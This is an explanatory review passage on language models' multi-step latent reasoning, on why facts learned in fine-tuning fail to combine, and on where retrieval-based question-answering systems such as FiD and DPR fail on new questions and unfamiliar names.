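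Later models do much better, even when the middle step is a number. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked questions such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step ones, compared with 9.7% and 3.9% for GPT-4. No model did much better than chance on four-step questions.

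Gemini scored 46% and 18% before Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question. The numbers contain no useful information, but they let the model do more computation before it answers. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off, so Greenblatt had to suppress it indirectly and marked any answer that came with visible reasoning as wrong. There is a small chance that some hidden reasoning got through. Guessing is a less likely explanation, because always giving the most common answer would score below 5%.

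By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra could handle longer chains. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani (2026) wrote 24 prompts and ran each at least 20 times, checking that the model used no reasoning tokens. In one prompt, the model has to work out which inventor gave Belgrade's airport its name, count the letters in that surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Astra always got this right, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was right 30% of the time.

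Subramani then made the question longer by describing Belgrade instead of naming it. Astra scored 70% when it had to work out the city from its position on the Danube, 62% when it also had to identify the river from Ulm, and 20% when it had to identify Ulm as Einstein's birthplace. Sol scored at most 4% on these versions. Subramani estimates Astra's limit at roughly four or five steps when some facts are fairly rare, and Sol's at two or three. The prompts are few and informal, but the gap between the models is too large to be chance.

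*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra also scored 100% on a lookup task with up to ten steps, on which GPT-5.5 had scored 63%. But that task may not require the model to recall any stored facts.

Much smaller models can fail even when the prompt contains all the facts they need. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), researchers trained models on a trillion tokens, then gave them prompts with three people's birth years and three statements, each pairing two people born in the same year. The models had to use one of these statements to find a birth year. The best model, with 8 billion weights, got about 50% right, compared with 33% for guessing. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that advantage.

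### Why learned facts don't chain

A model can also learn facts in fine-tuning, the later training on specific examples that T5-11B and BART received, but be unable to combine them. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, taught six models biomedical and academic facts that were almost all new to them. For example, they taught a model which gene is expressed in the embryo and which drug targets that gene, then asked which drug targets the gene expressed in the embryo. The models recalled at least 97% of the individual facts but answered only 5–18% of the two-step questions correctly.

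To find out why, Dai and colleagues copied a model's internal representation of the starting entity from one layer to another while it was answering. With the best choice of layers, accuracy rose to 18–54%. Copying a representation of an unrelated fact helped much less. They conclude that fine-tuning stores the facts in early or late layers, where the middle layers that do the chaining can't use them. They then added a training objective that makes a middle layer's representation of the entity more like a later layer's. This nearly doubled two Qwen models' accuracy on two-step questions and raised two Llama models' accuracy by about a fifth.

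Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, disputes this remedy. Shi changed facts that models had already learned, such as a person's citizenship. After ordinary fine-tuning to change the citizenship to Japan, for example, a model would correctly name Japan as the person's country, but when asked for the head of state of that person's country, it would often name the old country's leader. Shi argues that fine-tuning teaches the model to output "Japan" without making its middle layers represent the person's country as Japan, so the model still uses the old country to find the head of state.

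Shi's method adds a training penalty for the distance between the model's internal state after a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of" this person and the original model's internal state after reading "Japan" in a neutral sentence. Three models trained this way answered 62–71% of two-step questions that depended on a changed fact, compared with 30% after ordinary fine-tuning and 11–25% with the remedy from Dai and colleagues. Before any changes, they had answered 51–54% of the corresponding questions about their original facts. But the models already knew the new middle entities in Shi's tests, such as Japan. Dai and colleagues used more obscure genes and drugs, for which a model may have no good representation to copy.

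Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found another obstacle by training small networks from scratch on invented facts. The networks learned every fact individually but trained on two-step questions about only some of them. They could answer new two-step questions if the second fact was among the facts used in those questions. Otherwise they stayed near chance, however long they trained. The lower layers identified the middle entity correctly, but the upper layers had mostly learned to turn a finished answer into output and couldn't look up another fact.

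Zhang and colleagues largely solved this with a looped design, which sends the network's results through the same layers again. The layers that look up the first fact can then also look up the second. GPT-6 Astra also has a looped design, and Subramani suspects it helps in the same way, by giving the model several chances to retrieve facts from its early layers. OpenAI instead attributes the improvement to the model's greater intelligence.

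## Why retrieval-based systems fail on new questions

A system that reads passages can fail at two stages. The retriever may find no passage with the answer, or the reader may give a wrong answer even when it has such a passage. Liu and colleagues examined both stages on Natural Questions, which had the most annotated test questions of the three datasets.

### Finding a passage

They counted a retrieval as successful if at least one of the top 20 passages contained a gold answer. By this measure, DPR's retriever, which FiD also uses, did worse on new questions, succeeding on 74.7% of compositional questions and 75.4% of novel-entity questions, compared with 89.5% of overlap questions. But the success rates for the two kinds of new question differ by only 0.7 points, with a margin of error of about 4, so this measure can't explain why FiD did worse on new combinations than on new names.

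FiD reads 100 passages, so the success rate for the top 100 matters more for its score. The last row of the table is FiD's score divided by that rate. This assumes that FiD never answers correctly without a passage that contains the answer, which a test described below shows is nearly true.

| | Overlap | Compositional | Novel entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in top 20 passages | 89.5% | 74.7% | 75.4% |
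| Answer in top 100 passages | 92.0% | 82.4% | 83.1% |
| Share of the latter that FiD answers correctly | 86% | 49% | 57% |

The table suggests that a better retriever alone would bring a smaller gain on new questions than the large one Liu and colleagues predict. If the retriever found answers to compositional questions as often as it does for overlap questions, and FiD still answered 49% of the questions with retrieved answers correctly, its score on compositional questions would rise from 40 to about 45. That is still 34 points below its score on overlap questions. Most of the gap therefore arises after retrieval, at least if retrieval counts as successful whenever the answer appears somewhere in the passages.

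### Passages that contain the answer but don't support it

That definition of success is generous. For the compositional question "Who played Mary in Christmas with the Kranks?", the gold answer is Felicity Huffman. Retrieval counts as successful because one passage about Huffman mentions that she appeared in the film. Another passage mentions that Julie Gonzalo is known for the same film, and FiD answered Julie Gonzalo. None of the passages mentions both Mary and the film, so even a perfect reader could not have worked out which actress was right. The retriever caused this error, but the table would count it as the reader's.

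Liu and colleagues contrast this with a novel-entity question, "Who played the detective in Little Boy Blue". One retrieved passage names the series, the detective and the actor, Stephen Graham. They suggest that passages for novel-entity questions more often contain all the information needed to answer, which would explain why new names are easier than new combinations even though the retriever seems equally successful on both. An obscure name may also help, because the few passages that mention it are likely to be about it. But they checked only a few questions, all with the pattern "who plays [entity] in [entity]", so they don't know how common the problem is.

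### What the reader does with its passages

To find out how much FiD depends on its passages, Liu and colleagues replaced some or all of them with random ones.

| Passages given to FiD | All questions | Overlap | Compositional | Novel entity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As retrieved | 53.1 | 78.9 | 40.0 | 47.7 |
| Half replaced with random ones | 53.2 | 78.3 | 39.9 | 48.3 |
| One containing the answer, the rest random | 55.5 | 74.3 | 46.1 | 54.0 |
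| All random | 3.6 | 5.1 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

When given only random passages, FiD answers almost no questions correctly, even overlap questions. BART answers 76% of overlap questions without any passages. FiD therefore doesn't fall back on remembered answers when its passages are useless.

When FiD is given one passage containing the answer among random ones, it scores about six points higher on both kinds of new question and slightly lower on overlap questions. The gap between overlap and compositional questions shrinks from 38.9 points to 28.2, while the gap between compositional and novel-entity questions stays at about 8. This test both guarantees that the answer is present and removes passages with plausible wrong answers, so it is unclear from the scores which change helped.

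They also don't measure reading ability cleanly, because a passage can contain the answer without supporting it. A year or a country can turn up in a passage about something else, and then even a good reader may fail. A reader may also answer correctly without support. If the passage about Huffman were the only one to mention the Kranks film, FiD could name her by elimination, without any evidence about Mary.

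Another possibility is that FiD chooses whichever plausible answer its passages mention most often. To test this, Liu and colleagues collected 544 questions that FiD had got wrong and whose passages mentioned its wrong answer more often than the gold answer. They hid enough mentions of the wrong answer to make the two counts equal. If FiD chose by counting, it should then have switched to the gold answer in many cases, but it did so in only 44 (8%). The researchers suggest that FiD instead takes its answer from the passage that seems most relevant.

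Memory can still influence a reader when the passage is relevant. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, trained T5 models to answer Natural Questions from a single passage. They then took questions that a model had answered correctly and changed the answer in the passage. When asked whom the United States fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany, even though the altered passage said that the country had declared war on Taiwan.

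They measured this tendency with a memorization ratio, p_o / (p_o + p_s), where p_o is how often the model gives the original answer and p_s is how often it gives the substitute. The ratio was 29.5% for training questions, 27.1% for development questions whose answers also occur in training, and only 1.5% for development questions with new answers. In the first two groups, the ratio rose from under 15% for a model with 60 million weights to at least 50% for one with 11 billion. It was also higher when the training passages were less relevant, presumably because the model had learned not to rely on them.

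These results are compatible with FiD's failure on random passages, because a random passage is unrelated to the question, while an altered passage keeps all the familiar context around the answer. FiD also reads many passages, so it may behave differently from a reader that reads only one.

The 1.5% figure suggests that readers rarely output a memorized answer instead of using the passage when the correct answer is new. But memorization may still reduce their accuracy. When Longpre and colleagues added altered passages to the training data, so that memorized answers were often wrong, the exact-match score on unaltered questions with new answers rose from 32.9 to 40.0. Some of that gain may have come simply from having more training examples.

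### Common patterns and common names

Liu and colleagues next studied which features of a question make it hard for the reader, using only questions for which the retriever had found a passage containing the answer. They turned each question into a pattern by blanking out its entities, treating all prepositions as the same and reducing words to their stems. A question about who plays a character in *Sons of Anarchy* can then have the same pattern as one about who plays a character in *Gavin and Stacey*.

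FiD was more accurate on patterns that were more common in the training questions. Riedel and colleagues estimate that its overall performance would improve by about 11% if it did equally well on all patterns. Extra training on rare patterns would probably achieve less, because some of those patterns are hard in themselves. The systems did worse on questions with more "other arguments", and superlatives such as "second largest" were among the hardest. Detailed questions like these would naturally have rarer patterns.

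Pattern frequency also doesn't explain why FiD does better on overlap questions, since common and rare patterns occur in similar proportions in all three groups. It doesn't explain the difference between the two kinds of new question either, because that difference is largest for the most common patterns.

Among compositional questions, however, accuracy was lower when the entity in the question was more common in the training questions. This is surprising, since closed-book systems do better on popular entities. Liu and colleagues read the questions with the most common entities and found that most were about countries. One question was how many farmers there are in the USA. Nearly all the retrieved passages were relevant, and one contained the gold answer, 3.2 million farmers. FiD instead answered 2.2 million, the number of farms given in another passage from the same Wikipedia article.

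Longpre and colleagues recorded a similar error on this question. When they replaced the number of farmers in the passage with "1000 sq metres", a reader that copies its answers gave the number of agricultural workers instead. A well-known subject has many passages full of similar facts, so retrieval is easier but the reader has more chances to pick the wrong fact.

Some of these questions also have more than one correct answer. For a question about the average salary of a US congressman, the gold answer is $174,000, which was right for 2012. FiD's answer was $169,300, the figure for 2008. In the development set, 50% of questions that name the US are ambiguous, according to annotations from an earlier study. Liu and colleagues don't give the rate for questions about less common entities, so this figure doesn't show that ambiguity makes the common ones harder.

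Riedel and his colleagues estimate that accuracy would rise by about four points if FiD did as well on compositional questions with common entities as on those with rare ones. But the comparison favours rare entities because it excludes every question for which the retriever found no answer. If rare names cause trouble mainly during retrieval, the analysis would not show this.

### Are unfamiliar names the problem?

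To test whether new names hurt the reader model's performance, Liu and colleagues took 100 novel-entity questions that each named a single entity. They replaced that entity with one from the training questions, in both the question and the retrieved passages, and ran FiD again. FiD gave the same answer as before to 73% of the questions.

Some of the other answers changed because of flaws in the procedure. In a question about who sings "Jai Ho", the entity linker had included a line of the lyrics in the title, so after the swap the song in the question no longer matched the one in the passages. Other answers changed only in precision, such as from "13 March 624 CE" to "624 CE". Three wrong answers became right. Riedel and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar names are not the main obstacle to finding the answer in the passages.

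The test doesn't evaluate the retriever, which had already selected passages using the original name. If it had selected the wrong pages, swapping the name afterwards could not have corrected that. An unchanged answer also doesn't prove that the reader interpreted the new name correctly. If all the passages are about the same song, the reader can find the singer without relying much on the title.

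Unfamiliar content still makes current models slightly less accurate. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and replaced all the names, dates and numbers with invented ones. On questions whose answers appear directly in the text, the accuracy of all nine models they tested fell by 2 to 9 points. For six of them, the drop was larger than chance would explain.

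The models' wrong answers to these questions matched the real-world fact at most 1% of the time, and 1.0–3.2% of the time on questions that required reasoning. Repeating a memorized answer, as the T5 models did in 2021, is therefore not the main cause of these errors. But the two tests differ, because a fully invented article contains little that could trigger recall of the original. When Tighidet and colleagues varied how many names and numbers they changed, accuracy was lowest when they changed around half and partly recovered when they changed them all. Text that contradicts facts about familiar things may be harder for models than text about unfamiliar things.

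The retriever's difficulties with unfamiliar names can be much larger. In *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (2021), Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues made questions by filling 24 templates, such as "Where was [E] born?", with entities from a database of facts. They compared DPR's retriever with BM25, a standard word-matching method. The table shows how often each method's top 20 passages contained the answer.

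| Questions | DPR | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 80.1% | 64.4% |
| All 24 templates, average | 49.7% | 72.0% |
| "Where was [E] born?" | 25.4% | 75.3% |

DPR did well on the most common entities but quickly got worse as entities became rarer. When asked who created the television series *Veep*, it retrieved passages about Beep the Meep, an alien from *Doctor Who* comics. BM25 has an advantage on such questions because the entity's exact name appears in the question and usually in the right passage too.

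DPR improved greatly after training on the question pattern. When trained on up to 8,000 birthplace questions about other people, it succeeded on 73.9% of the test questions, close to BM25. Sciavolino and colleagues ensured that the names and places in the training and test questions had no words in common, so DPR had not simply learned the answers. Training on a different wording, "What is the birthplace of [E]?", worked just as well. But training on birthplaces lowered DPR's success rate on Natural Questions from 80.1% to 62.8%.

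Most of the improvement came from changing how DPR represents passages. Retraining only the part of DPR that represents passages gave a success rate of 72.8%, compared with 45.4% for retraining only the part that represents questions. Broader training data also helped. A version of DPR trained on a sample of the generated questions that RePAQ searches averaged 59.3% across the templates, compared with 45.1% for an equivalent version trained on Natural Questions.

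These results are consistent with DPR's 75.4% success rate on novel-entity questions. Those questions often follow patterns common in the training set, such as asking who sings or wrote a song. The 2022 labels therefore don't test the hardest case for DPR, which is a rare name in an unfamiliar pattern.

Newer retrievers have overtaken BM25 on many tests. *RARE* (2026) reports that current retrievers based on learned representations outperform it on Wikipedia, and by a smaller margin on financial, legal and patent documents, because those documents resemble each other more. Retrievers still have difficulty with invented names. In *SynthWorlds*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) built two collections of about 6,300 documents that described the same facts, one with real names and the other with invented ones. When they gave language models all the documents needed to answer a question, plus some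 irrelevant ones, the models did as well or better with invented names. But when a retriever had to find the documents, it consistently found fewer of the right ones in the collection with invented names, even though it was built on a recent language model, GPT-5-mini.

Results on a benchmark called FictionalHot seem to show a far more serious failure. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *ReSeek*, made the benchmark by sampling 10% of the questions from seven existing benchmarks and having GPT-5 replace the real entities with invented ones. Taylor Swift, for example, became Lila Starling. GPT-5 also wrote an encyclopedia-style document to support each new answer, and the researchers added these documents to a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The table gives exact-match scores for systems built on a model with 7 billion weights. The last three are search agents, including the team's own ReSeek, which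 is trained to judge whether each search result is useful before it continues.

| System | Natural Questions | FictionalHot |
|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 34.9 | 1.2 |
| Search-R1 | 39.3 | 3.4 |
| ZeroSearch | 43.6 | 3.1 |
| ReSeek | 46.9 | 6.1 |

Another table in the paper gives 38.8 for one version of ReSeek on FictionalHot, which is probably a misplaced decimal point.

The two columns differ in wording, facts, answers and supporting documents as well as names, because GPT-5 changed all of them. Many of the original questions also came from benchmarks that require several steps. Li and colleagues argue that FictionalHot isolates reasoning from stored knowledge, because ReSeek scores about the same with 3 billion weights (5.9) as with 7 billion.

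Another of their results casts doubt on this. When they replaced the document collection with Google Search, which can't find the invented documents, ReSeek's score barely changed, from 6.1 to 5.9. A system that used those documents should have lost nearly all its points without them, though they present the small change as expected. ReSeek evidently got little from the documents even when they were available, perhaps because its retriever rarely found them. FictionalHot's low scores therefore don't show that readers fail when they have the right passage about an unfamiliar entity.
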